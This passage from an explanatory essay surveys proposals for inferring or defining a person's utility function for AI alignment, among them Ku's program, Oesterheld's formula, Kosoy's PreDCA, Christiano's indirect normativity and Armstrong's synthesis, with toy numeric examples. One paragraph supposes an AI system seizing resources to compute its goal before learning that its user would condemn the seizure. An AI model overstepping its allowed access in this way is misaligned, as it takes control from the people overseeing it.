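If these versions of Alice cast weighted votes, the café wins. But if she is less likely to think about her health, so that the likelihoods are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the first two weights become 0.162 and 0.210, and doughnuts win. This rule could assign someone who rarely reflects the preferences of her unreflective self. Giving her standards more weight would avoid this, but someone has to choose how much.

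The program repeats the procedure for each brain. It then translates each person's utility function from that person's concepts into the things in the world those concepts refer to, and applies a social welfare function again.

### Weights and normative assumptions

Whether a map commutes is a mathematical question. Compression and ambition reflect views about what makes a good explanation. Coherence and instrumental rationality are normative assumptions, because they penalize interpretations that make Alice mistaken. The second stage's premise that her higher-order standards have authority over her other preferences is also normative.

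The preferences attributed to Alice depend on the weights of the criteria as well as the criteria themselves, and the programmer can't find the right weights by examining her brain. Suppose Alice had read the doughnut shop's opening hours before she set out. If she still believed that the shop was closed, her beliefs were poor but her choices were sensible, and she prefers doughnuts. If eating at the café was a slip, her beliefs were fine but her choice was poor, and she prefers the café. Let the false-belief account score 0.6 for coherence and 1 for instrumental rationality, and let the slip account score 1 and 0.7. With equal weights, the slip account averages 0.85 and the false-belief account 0.80. If instrumental rationality counts twice as much as coherence, the false-belief account averages about 0.87 and the slip account 0.80.

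Ku has described the project as a scaffold in which critics can replace any component with a philosophical theory they prefer. That makes the assumptions easy to find and change, but it doesn't show which version is correct.

One commenter went further and asked for whom the winning interpretation is supposed to be a better explanation. A being that could calculate Alice's brain particle by particle would predict her perfectly without mentioning beliefs or desires. The commenter would want to tell such a being to model people by people's own standards of what counts as a belief or a desire. Ku had already answered a related doubt by saying that beliefs and desires are real because they are physical states that play the right role. But that answer doesn't settle the dispute about weights, which is over which role is the right one.

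### What counts as distortion

Ku defines distortion as any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying one's higher-order standards, and expects examples to include noise, biases and mere associations. If Alice comes to love jazz only because it reminds her of a friend, the change is a distortion unless one of her standards calls for it.

A questioner objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste, and that this theory would treat much of what makes people unique as distortion. Ku replied that "distortion" doesn't cover everything irrational about a person. The simulation has to place each continuation in particular circumstances, and the weighting corrects for the influence of those circumstances. A standard that other standards overrule isn't a distortion either, but more like a reason outweighed by stronger ones. Ku also doubted that any norms apply to all agents,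 and pointed out that even a shared norm can preserve people's individuality by depending on their current state.

Another critic worried that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they are caught up in, and that many might want to protect those views from further reflection. Ku answered that such a wish matters little unless the standards people appeal to when they reflect support it.

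This definition is clear as long as the first stage has found the right standards. If the first stage misclassifies one of Alice's habits as a higher-order standard, the second stage will preserve the habit and count her resistance to it as distortion. Ku takes no official position on what people's standards are, but suspects that they amount to some form of *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person's principles and particular judgements support one another.

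### Lotteries, outcomes and computing time

The 2019 version of the program returns only a ranking of outcomes. A questioner asked how to use a ranking to choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that the preferences would probably have to cover lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would then provide a utility function, but not for a simulated Alice who stood by the usual answers to Allais's problem, because those answers violate the theorem's independence axiom.

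The same questioner noticed that the result depends on how the model divides the world into outcomes. Suppose one version of Alice ranks the café first, doughnuts second and a sandwich third. A second version swaps the café and the doughnuts, and a third swaps the doughnuts and the sandwich. Each of these two disagrees with the first version about one pair of outcomes. If the model lists the café's two dining rooms separately, even though no version of Alice cares which room she sits in, the second version disagrees with the first about two pairs, while the third still disagrees about one. A social welfare function that picks the ranking closest to all the others could then give a different answer. Ku replied that the initial version of the program assumes a given list of outcomes, perhaps from an oracle or from the AI system's own model of the world.

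A related problem is that Alice's concepts may not match anything in the model. The program starts from her sense data and interprets her other concepts as combinations of them, such as "whatever causes these sensations". That could work for doughnuts, but if Alice cares about the fate of her soul and souls don't exist, the best match in the model may be something she doesn't care about.

According to Ku, every part of the program is computable in principle except its measure of compression, which uses Kolmogorov complexity. A finite approximation could replace this measure, but two approximations might lead to different interpretations of the same brain. Ku says that the computing time for the other parts may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". Ku had written automated tests for about 42 per cent of the program's procedures, mostly the simpler ones, because code for an infinitely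 powerful computer is hard to test on a real one.

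## Assigning a utility function to any physical system

Lewis and Ku both start with a person, so they never have to decide which physical systems have desires. A more general method would take a description of the physical world, pick out the agents in it and return a utility function for each. It would have to produce sensible results for rocks as well as brains.

### Programs in a rock

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose a program goes from state A to state B and back to A. A rock changes slightly all the time as it warms, cools and loses atoms, so over three minutes it passes through three different physical states, s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and s<sub>3</sub>. If we define A as "s<sub>1</sub> or s<sub>3</sub>" and B as "s<sub>2</sub>",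 the rock goes from A to B to A. The same method works for a program that simulates Alice's brain, so we would have as much reason to attribute her desires to the rock as to her.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program also specifies what would happen in states and with inputs that never occur, while Putnam's labels cover only what the rock actually did. Chalmers found that requiring an object to match the program in those cases too is not quite enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could still do so for simple automata. He therefore also required the program's states to have parts, such as separate memory cells, with each part corresponding to a separate part of the object. A rock has no parts that affect one another in the way a simulation of Alice's brain would need.

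These conditions limit which programs an object counts as running, but they don't determine the goals of those programs. A rock does implement the program "stay put", and no agent could score higher on a utility function that rewards staying put. Several researchers have tried to use Bayes' rule to exclude such goals.

### Patterns in a cellular automaton

*Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (Oesterheld, 2015) defines a utility function for any object in a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that change state in steps by a fixed rule. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, where each cell is on or off and its next state depends on its neighbours. Economists' formal versions of utilitarianism take the agents and their utility functions as given, but a grid of cells doesn't specify either, so the theory has to define both.

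Let s be a pattern of cell values in some part of the grid at a particular time, and let u assign a number to every possible history of the grid. Then

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

Oesterheld concedes that a pattern contains no "true intentions" for u to match. He therefore treats u as the goal of an imaginary being that chose the pattern. P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational being who wanted to maximise u would have chosen s. For P(u), he suggests the simplicity prior, which favours functions with short descriptions.

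For example, a three-by-three patch of cells has 512 possible patterns. Suppose the patch contains a glider, a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally, and the glider is about to destroy a block of cells elsewhere. The numbers are invented, and we assume no other utility function gives the glider any probability.

| What u rewards | Prior | Patterns that do equally well | P(s given u) | Posterior |
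|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all histories score the same | 1/2 | 512 | 1/512 | 10% |
| Disorder | 1/8 | 256 | 1/256 | 5% |
| Destruction of the block | 1/32 | 4 | 1/4 | 80% |
| Exactly this pattern in this patch | 1/2,048 | 1 | 1 | 5% |

Disorder increases with or without the glider, so the glider's contribution to it is hardly evidence of a goal. The last function fits perfectly but has a low prior, because describing it requires listing all nine cells. For a pattern that does nothing in particular, most of the probability should go to the function that rewards nothing. Oesterheld expects his formula to treat rocks this way.

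His aim is ethical, so he then adds up the expected utilities of all patterns at all times. He acknowledges that this sum can be infinite and that it depends on the arbitrary scale of each utility function.

The imaginary chooser is a bigger problem for anyone who wants Alice's utility function. Someone who wanted to wake people up would choose an alarm clock, so the formula assigns alarm clocks the goal of waking people up. It would assign Alice whatever goals her brain is well designed to achieve, and reproductive success, which Christiano suggested, would be a strong candidate. The formula also needs a theory of what a rational chooser would do, and Oesterheld points out that decision theorists disagree about this. He leaves both probabilities on the right-hand side as parameters, so the utility function depends on how they are specified.

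### Agents and devices

In 2018 the AI researchers Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed a test of whether an object is better described as an agent or as a device. A *device* is a program that turns inputs directly into outputs. An *agent* is a goal combined with a planner that usually takes the best action and otherwise acts at random. The test gives simpler descriptions of either kind a higher prior probability, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the object is an agent.

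Suppose an object makes ten moves on a grid of 256 squares, following the only shortest route around a wall to some square. Naming that square as the goal takes 8 bits. If the planner picks the best of four moves 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise, it makes each observed move with probability 0.925. The agent description therefore has a probability of 0.925<sup>10</sup> / 256 ≈ 0.0018. The description of a device that lists the ten moves has a probability of 1/4<sup>10</sup>, about one in a million. If an agent and such a device were equally likely beforehand, the object is almost certainly an agent.

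If the object instead moves ten squares in a straight line, the agent description still gets 0.0018. But a device that keeps going in one direction might take only 5 bits to describe and so gets 1/32, or about 0.03. The probability that the object is an agent is then about 5 per cent, which seems right for a rolling ball.

Whether a system looks like a device depends on the observer's prior and on which programs count as short. It can also depend on how much the observer has seen. For example, someone walking down a straight corridor would look like a device until they turned the first corner.

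### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how far an object pursues a given goal. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to something if this helps us predict what it does. For a utility function U, they consider the most random policy that achieves each possible level of expected utility. With a single decision, these are the familiar noisily rational policies. The score is the average of

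log(probability the model gives to the action taken) − log(1 / number of actions),

using whichever of these policies predicts best. Zero means that U is no better than guessing.

Their main example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right, each with probability one half. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives this a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability the model gives to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. The table adds scores, calculated in the same way, for other mice and for a utility function that depends only on where the mouse ends up.

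| Mouse | Score for cheese | Score for place |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |

The measure has some attractive properties. Doubling U doesn't change the score, an agent scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, and a choice among more actions can produce a higher score because it provides more evidence.

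But the measure does not show which utility function a person has. The mouse that avoids cheese scores as highly as the one that seeks it, because multiplying U by −1 also leaves the score unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues mention that agents that do worse than chance could get a negative score, which would distinguish the two mice. Using this to infer Alice's utility function would require assuming that she does better than chance at getting what she wants.

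An investigator who doesn't know a system's utility function can search a class of functions for the one with the highest score, but has to choose the class, and that choice can determine whether the system counts as having a goal. For example, a mouse that always goes left has no goal if utility may depend only on cheese, but pursues one perfectly if utility may depend on the mouse's location.

The measure also can't reliably separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects some target only through certain intermediate variables, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. If Alice's work affects what she can buy only through her wages, for example, she will seem to pursue the wages at least as strongly as the things she wants to buy.

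### Counting the policies that do as well

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy compares an agent with random alternatives. Let G be a program and U a utility function. Her measure is

g(G | U) = −log<sub>2</sub> Pr(a random policy does at least as well as G's own policy, judged by U).

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as G, then g is 10. Each time that fraction halves, g rises by 1.

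A summary of Kosoy's work, *PreDCA*, writes this formula correctly but describes the probability in words as the chance that a random policy does *worse*, which would reverse the measure. A program that beats 1,023 of every 1,024 random policies would score −log<sub>2</sub>(1023/1024), about 0.001, and a program that beats none of them would get the highest score. The formulas originally contained a related error, which the author corrected after a reader noticed it. Kosoy works with losses, which an agent tries to minimize, so the inequality changes direction when losses are translated into utilities.

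The probability that G has utility function U is then proportional to

2<sup>−K(U)</sup> / Pr(a random policy does at least as well) = 2<sup>g − K(U)</sup>,

where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U. A utility function is therefore a good candidate if it is simple and few policies do as well by it. The difference g − K(U) also measures how much of an agent the program is. A table is perfect at being exactly the table it is, but the utility function that rewards this needs a complete description of the table.

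### An exact copy of a brain

One commenter on *PreDCA* thought this penalty would not be enough to exclude a function that gives 1 to anything that behaves exactly like the commenter's brain and 0 to everything else. The greedy account of Alice uses the same kind of reward function.

Suppose a person's policy covers 1,000 situations with two possible actions each, and a program of k = 200 bits produces it. Listing the policy takes n = 1,000 bits. If all policies are equally likely, a random one has a 2<sup>−1000</sup> chance of matching the person's exactly. The function "behave exactly like this brain" takes about k bits to write, so its score is n − k = 800.

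| Utility function | K(U) | Chance that a random policy does as well | g | g − K(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behave exactly like this brain | 200 | 2<sup>−1000</sup> | 1,000 | 800 |
| A sensible goal, pursued with many mistakes | 50 | 2<sup>−600</sup> | 600 | 550 |
| The same goal, pursued almost perfectly | 50 | 2<sup>−990</sup> | 990 | 940 |

The copying function is 2<sup>250</sup> times more probable than the sensible goal of someone who makes many mistakes. If 2<sup>m</sup> policies serve the sensible goal at least as well as the person does, the goal's score is n − m − K(U). This beats the copying function's score of n − k only if m + K(U) is less than k. Covering more situations lowers the sensible goal's score relative to the copying function's, because m grows with every mistake and every choice that doesn't matter to the goal, while k, the length of the brain's program, stays the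 same.

Oesterheld's formula has the same weakness if his chooser treats all equally good patterns as equally likely. Describing the glider took about one bit per cell, but a large, orderly pattern might need far fewer bits than it has cells, so "exactly this pattern" would be a strong candidate for the utility function.

Another commenter answered that the random policies should come from a simplicity prior, under which a policy that takes k bits to write has a probability of roughly 2<sup>−k</sup>. Kosoy uses the same idea in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She scores each U by taking the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as the agent and subtracting K(U). The copying function now scores about 200 − 200 = 0. Suppose a program needs at least 160 bits to serve the sensible goal as well as the person does. The sensible goal then scores 160 − 50 = 110, which is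 higher than the copying function's score.

This answers the commenter's objection, but the sensible goal may score only slightly higher than the copying function. Suppose somebody with unlimited computing time writes a general planner of c bits that serves any given goal at least as well as Alice serves her own. Combining the planner with her goal gives a policy of about K(U) + c bits, so her goal can't score more than about c. The margin over the copying function therefore depends on how short a planner can be, however complex her behaviour is. Kosoy expects to replace this simplicity measure with one that accounts for computing resources, which could make the margin larger.

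Another commenter pointed out that the formula may still rank a bad approximation of people's values above their real values. Suppose one utility function rewards certain chemical states in human brains, and another rewards the kind of happiness people would endorse if they were much wiser. Putting everyone's brain in a vat and making it feel happy would satisfy only the first. An ordinary person's behaviour might serve both about equally well. If the chemical version is 100 bits shorter, the formula makes it 2<sup>100</sup> times more probable. A simplicity prior strong enough to reject the copying function also rejects people's real values if those values are complicated and people don't pursue them well enough for their behaviour to reveal them.

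### Finding the user

PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance") is Kosoy's proposal for an AI system that uses this measure. The system would look for agents that could have prevented it from existing, pick out its user among them, and then maximise the user's utility function.

The system must first determine which programs are running. Its hypotheses cover both the physical world and the outputs of all possible programs. A program is running if a different output would have made the world look different. For example, suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. Because these probabilities differ by 0.7, Kosoy's formalism gives a probability of at most 0.3 that the program isn't running.

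This also answers Putnam, because changing the output of a program that simulates Alice would change what Alice does but would leave the rock unchanged. The test can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, since a closer look might reveal effects nobody had noticed.

Ordinary probability theory can't express the test, because it treats the output of a calculation such as 2 + 2 as certain and would count every program as running. Kosoy's framework, *infra-Bayesianism*, lets the system leave some probabilities undetermined within a range.

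A *precursor* is an agent that, by acting differently, could have stopped the AI system from existing. Precursors include the person who switched it on, but also a cat that could have gnawed through the power cable and distant aliens who could have invaded. Kosoy suggests several ways to narrow the list. The system could look for the precursor it affects most directly, such as someone who sits in the same room and reads everything on its screen. It could also check that the candidate's g is in the human range, or use a rough model of what a human is.

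The system then serves the utility function that the user had before the system started. It would gain nothing by changing Alice's tastes through advertising, because it would still judge her lunches by her earlier values. It would also keep using those earlier values if she later changed her values for good reasons. Kosoy defends this by arguing that the user's program determines what they would do in every situation, including how they would think about a new moral argument.

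Finding that program is hard, because infinitely many programs could have produced everything Alice has done so far. *PreDCA* would choose the one with the highest g − K(U). This is a rule of charity, because it favours the program that most resembles a competent agent with a simple goal, even if Alice's actual brain is messier. It is also unclear where Alice ends and her surroundings begin. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks whether her inputs and outputs are light on the retina and muscle movements, or signals at the edge of the brain, and whether her inner monologue counts as either.

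### Agents that fall short of the ideal

Kosoy agrees that no utility function is the right one for a rock. She expects the assigned utility function to become more stable as an agent becomes more capable. She conjectured that if a perfect agent could follow the same policy under two different utility functions, then near any given history the two functions differ only in scale and zero point. A later note in the agenda says that the conjecture as stated is false, though other versions might be true.

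People are not ideal agents, and Kosoy has conceded that the utility function probably becomes somewhat ambiguous when g is finite. She thinks one could perhaps resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily, or have the system avoid actions that would be bad under any candidate utility function.

Choosing arbitrarily among candidate utility functions is harmless only if they lead to similar actions. Alice's candidates differ on whether she should take the detour. A cautious system could leave her alone, but with enough candidates there might be little it could safely do.

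*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also acknowledges that we can probably infer the utility function more or less perfectly only from an agent that is already close to optimal, and such an agent doesn't need help. For any other agent, errors in the inferred function might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more competently. Kosoy's main suggestion is to give the system a different advantage over the user, such as faster computers or the ability to run programs that the user can't.

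She answers the objection that people have no utility functions by saying that asking whether an AI system is good or safe already treats us as having roughly well-defined values. She compares this to the sun's centre of mass, an idea astronomers use without difficulty even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. The comparison would be convincing if the candidate utility functions agreed as closely as the candidate centres of mass, which differ so little that the choice between them barely affects the planets' orbits. But Alice's competing utility functions imply opposite choices about lunch.

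The framework had another problem with human values. It originally required that running more programs could never make the world worse, which made the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome, but many people can imagine something worse, such as endless torture. Kosoy at first had only speculative solutions, but a later note in the agenda reports a "seemingly satisfactory solution".

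By 2023, the proposal had become Physicalist Superimitation, which Kosoy later renamed Computational Superimitation. The system would receive a person's policy and pursue the same goals more competently. She described the proposal as informal and less central to her work than the general theory of agents. Her undated funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists it as one candidate approach and gives her group's main topics as learning theory, agents that reason about their own computations, and interactions between several agents.

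### A committee with one utility function

In an earlier exchange with Kosoy, Christiano asked what this kind of method would return for a committee. To him, the right answer seemed to be the outcome of some bargaining process among the members, and he didn't see how asking which preferences the committee satisfies most effectively would produce it.

Kosoy first considered a committee whose choices are *efficient*, meaning that no available alternative would be better for one member without being worse for another. Such a committee behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of its members' utilities. An investigator who observes enough of its choices can find the weights.

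She conceded that the resulting compromise may not survive when new options appear. Suppose the committee has two members and can give them any utilities x and y with 2x + y ≤ 12. They agree on the *Nash bargain*, which maximises xy, and get 3 and 6. This looks like the choice of an agent that maximises 2x + y. Then a powerful AI system makes any utilities with x + y ≤ 20 possible. Maximising 2x + y now gives the first member 20 and the second nothing, whereas a new Nash bargain would give them 10 each. The first outcome is efficient, but the second member would never have agreed to it.

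Christiano mainly objected that real committees haven't reached an efficient compromise, and that assuming they have avoids the difficulty. The same objection applies to a person whose habits and plans conflict. If an investigator infers weights for Alice's model-based and habitual systems from her lunch choices, those weights describe how the conflict usually turns out at lunch, and may be a poor guide to how she would want to settle it when choosing a career.

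Kosoy answered that one can model irrationality as a lack of time to think. Her example is a patient who wants whichever pill works but takes a homeopathic one, because he has never worked out what a controlled trial implies. He would choose conventional medicine after enough thought, so her method would infer that he prefers the pill that works. This handles mistaken beliefs well, but it's less clear what it implies for Alice at the shop door, who already knows what she is buying. It also relies on a model of what the patient would conclude if he had longer to think. Christiano preferred to predict the result of this reflection directly, without first looking for a utility function in people's existing behaviour.

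## Defining a person's utility as the result of a procedure

If Christiano is right that we should predict where a person's reflection would lead, we can give up looking for a utility function that Alice already has. We can instead choose a procedure and define her utility function as whatever it returns when we apply it to her. *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a formula:

U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

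By definition, a fully specified procedure without random steps returns at most one answer. The hard part is justifying the choice of procedure.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity*. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* contrasts it with specifying an AI system's values directly.

Yudkowsky had proposed an informal version in 2004, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed. The proposal covers humanity as a whole, so it doesn't return a utility function for Alice, but one of its difficulties applies to her too. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that there may be no single self that someone wishes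 they were. At home, Alice might wish she were immune to doughnuts, but at a birthday party she might wish she thought less about food.

### A brain model with an unlimited computer

Christiano (2012) expressed the idea mathematically in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He claimed that, as far as he knew, his formalization was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI system pursued it without caveats. He did not consider it an adequate solution.

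The definition uses H, a mathematical model of a particular person's brain, and T, an ideal computer with no limits on speed or memory. Christiano defines H through a brute-force search for a model that explains a set of neuroimaging data. If the data come from Alice, a simulated Alice sits at a terminal connected to T, thinks for as long as she likes, and returns an answer.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) describes this answer as a utility function. Christiano explains in the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation*, his short summary of the proposal, that the answer would probably be just a number, which the AI system tries to make as large as possible. The simulated Alice could use T to simulate the AI system, watch what it does, and choose the number accordingly. Her utility function is then implicit in the numbers she would return for different ways the world might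 go.

The procedure can define a person's utility even if nobody runs it. The number of primes below 2 to the power of 2<sup>100</sup> is well defined, and a mathematician can estimate it from a general theorem even though nobody could ever count them all. Similarly, an AI system might be confident, without running the simulation, that the simulated Alice would object to torture.

One commenter doubted that the system could get even this far. Suppose we replace the neuroimaging data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and add a search for the data that match it. The definition still picks out the same brain, and we would still expect its owner to object to torture, but the AI system could not learn this from the definition. The raw neuroimaging data might be almost as unhelpful to a system that doesn't yet have much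 computing power. Christiano replied that the system could notice how well people predict one another, and either borrow their models or ask them. The commenter wondered what the system could ask, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally.

A system that can't yet predict what the simulated Alice would decide might also do harm while it tries to find out. Its goal depends on her decision, so it might seize resources to calculate that decision before it learns that she would have condemned the seizure.

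### Specifying the right person

*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011), published four months before the formalisation, describes dangers in using simplicity to specify a person. If the universe follows simple laws, the shortest program that reproduces Alice's brain recordings may be a simulation of the entire universe. To use invented numbers, the laws and initial state might take 1,000 bits and the location of her brain another 500, while a direct description of her brain might take trillions. The shorter program contains Alice but doesn't separate her from everything else, so it has no obvious place to attach the terminal. A far more powerful agent might also be simulating Alice. If it could alter her surroundings, it could control the results of the experiment, and the answer would reflect its wishes instead of hers.

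A model that people could build and check would have to leave things out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives hunger as an example. People are less charitable and think less clearly when they are hungry, which is a reason to leave it out. But being able to suffer from hunger is also part of what makes us care about other people's suffering. Whoever builds the model has to decide whether a version of Alice who never gets hungry is a better or worse judge of her values, and they can't determine this from the neuroimaging data.

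### What could go wrong at the terminal

A commenter on Christiano's summary suggested that someone locked in a box for a lifetime to answer one moral question might become resentful or mentally ill, and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with an unlimited computer would probably start by creating pleasant surroundings and company, either copies of themselves or simulations of other people.

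The same commenter saw new risks in this freedom, because small early decisions about the surroundings could influence every later decision. Someone who begins by creating an attractive companion might go on to stimulate their own pleasure directly, or might put off the question forever. Another commenter thought it was far too hard for one person to found a productive society while keeping everyone's values, including their own, from drifting.

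The simulated Alice would also learn that she exists only in a hypothetical situation. Christiano notes that anyone who finds an infinitely powerful computer in front of them can infer this, and that it might change how much they think hypothetical people matter. The discovery is awkward if Alice is partly selfish. The real Alice wants a good lunch for herself, but the simulated Alice, who is just as selfish, might want a good lunch for the simulated Alice, and reward the AI system for serving her instead.

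The procedure might also never produce an answer, because the simulated Alice could accidentally start a program that never stops. T could interrupt anything that runs for more than a million years, but Christiano wants Alice to be able to run calculations of any length. One commenter suggested letting T report whether a given program will ever stop. No real computer can do this for every program, but T is only part of a definition and doesn't have to be built.

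Christiano himself wouldn't want anyone to run an AI system with these values. He thought a precise definition was useful because people could raise concrete objections to it.

### Combining judgements Alice already makes

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda relies more on judgements Alice already makes than on what she would decide after centuries of thought. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI system does most of the inference, but people have to supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of combining preferences.

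The basic unit is a *partial preference*, a judgement that one situation is better than another within some mental model. For example, Alice might imagine the afternoon after a café lunch and the afternoon after doughnuts, and feel that the first is better. To count such judgements as preferences is a normative assumption, which Armstrong makes openly. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Find Alice's partial preferences and translate the ideas in them, such as "healthy", into descriptions of the real world.
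2. Sort them by level. Preferences about lunch are on the lowest level, and preferences about her own preferences are above them.
3. Rescale, or *normalise*, the preferences so that their strengths are comparable.
4. Combine them from the top level down, using the results at each level to decide how to combine the preferences below it.

Suppose that when Alice plans her day at home, she rates the café 4, a sandwich 3 and doughnuts 0. When she stands at the shop door, she rates doughnuts 50, a sandwich 10 and the café 0. The two sets of ratings use different scales, so we rescale each to run from 0 to 1. Her one preference about these preferences is that her cravings count half as much as her plans.

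| Lunch | Planning at home | At the shop door | Total with equal weights | Total with cravings at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sandwich | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Doughnuts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the café and the doughnuts tie. Alice's preference about her cravings breaks the tie, and the last column is her utility function for lunch.

Another rule for rescaling would have broken the tie without using that preference. It rescales each set so that the gap between its best option and its average is 1. With equal weights, the café then gets 2.4 and the doughnuts 1.67. If the sandwich were sweeter, and scored 0.25 at home and 0.8 at the shop door, the same rule would give the café 1.71 and the doughnuts 2.5. The winner would therefore depend on how sweet the sandwich is, even though Alice wouldn't choose the sandwich in either case.

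In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong tried the method on an agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. Working through the example led him to suspect there is a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the one in his agenda.

### What the synthesis leaves to the programmer

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, sympathises with Armstrong's agenda but suspects that much of the difficulty is hidden in its steps. The AI system can find a partial preference only if it knows which mental model Alice was using, and can translate it only if it divides up the world as she does. Today, the goal "keep Alice healthy" and a detailed description of healthy organs would lead to much the same treatment. With better technology they could lead to different treatments, because someone who wants to be healthy might happily become a cyborg, while someone who wants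 to preserve those organs would refuse. Steiner worries that training a system only to predict people will push it towards the more detailed description.

A critic replied that people's brains also encode the world differently, yet travellers manage to learn what foreigners value. Steiner accepted this for everyday cases, but he thinks people who agree about those cases can still disagree widely about unfamiliar questions, such as what a utopia should be like. An AI system might have to act on such questions.

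He is also wary of the top-down order, because people often say things about how to weigh their values that would be disastrous if carried out. For example, Alice might sincerely want all her preferences to be consistent without realising that this would eliminate some she cherishes. Carlsmith asks why preferences about preferences should have this authority, since wanting a colleague to fail and wanting to be rid of that wish are both just desires.

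Such preferences can also conflict. If Alice sometimes thinks that her plans should count for less because she worries too much about food, the procedure needs a rule for combining this with her wish to discount her cravings. A third level of preferences might supply the rule, but at some point Alice has no further opinions and the programmer has to choose the rule. And if she forms some of her judgements only when a question prompts them, the list of partial preferences depends on which questions she happened to consider.

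A commenter on the agenda observed that once someone has chosen a model of people and a procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" for an AI system to check the result against. Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he writes about *synthesising* a utility function instead of learning it.

### Different routes to different values

Carlsmith imagines a robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" into a slot. We could make this robot more intelligent and check that the slot still contained the same goal. He assumes that people have no such slot. Without one, we can't test whether a procedure preserves a person's true values, because the procedure is supposed to define them.

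Defining a person's utility as the result of a procedure is a problem if the result depends on the order in which things happen. People often acquire values by accident, for instance by falling in love with someone who reads the Stoics. Carlsmith suspects that idealised reflection might work the same way, so two versions of a person could read all the same books in different orders and end up wanting different things.

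Factual beliefs need not depend on the order in which someone encounters the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gives to each piece of evidence, and multiplication gives the same result in any order. No comparable rule governs changes in what people want. Suppose a novel defends selfishness and an essay defends altruism, and each convinces Alice only if she reads it first. The simulated Alice reads both, but her final utility function depends on which she reads first. Ten independent pairs of this kind would give 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible utility functions.

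It is unclear whether we should exclude the novel as a bad influence. Carlsmith supposes that it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, and that an altruist learns that reading it would make her an egoist. She now sees the novel as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would think that it had opened her eyes. Her later approval proves little, because effective brainwashing would produce the same approval.

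### Choosing the procedure

The least controversial way to idealise someone is to imagine them with all the relevant information. Like Bernheim's standard for mistakes, this corrects for false beliefs but not for temptation.

Full information might also turn a person into someone they no longer recognise. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that carry out a calculation he can't explain to the ordinary Joe, who would rather create a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe insists that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. He might have discovered something precious, or his values might have become alien, and Carlsmith doubts that there is a fact about which of these is true.

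Alice could choose the procedure herself, but she may favour different procedures on different days. Her choice could also be a mistake by her own standards, for example if the procedure locked in her present false beliefs. We could ask which procedure she would choose after idealised reflection, but we would first need to choose a procedure for that reflection. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting methods to settle the matter by a vote, using the best method. Adding checks doesn't help him either. He imagines ten copies of himself approving each step after thinking for a thousand years, but then wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies.

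Every design includes judgements about what is valuable. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* liked Christiano's design because it makes weaker assumptions about the nature of morality than Ku's, which weights possible continuations of a person by that person's own standards. But Christiano's design still lets one person, in a very strange situation, make the final judgement.

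Carlsmith thinks people could reject the result even if every procedure gave the same one. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that what his friend would become under certain conditions is only another fact, and the friend can decide how to respond to it. On this view, people partly create their values by choosing, and a calculation about hypothetical selves cannot replace those choices.

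### A good enough answer

One reply, made in *Implementing our considered judgment*, is that the procedure only has to find a very good answer, not the best possible one, because a very good machine could then design a better successor. Armstrong wants a theory of human values to guarantee that noise, or a different choice of definitions, won't lead to a terrible outcome.

Carlsmith accepts part of this. He expects that hardly any of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats, however much they disagree about other things. If so, eating bricks would be a mistake for him even though no single idealised self has the final say. An investigator could test how far such agreement extends by having an emulation of Alice reflect on things in many different orders and comparing the results.

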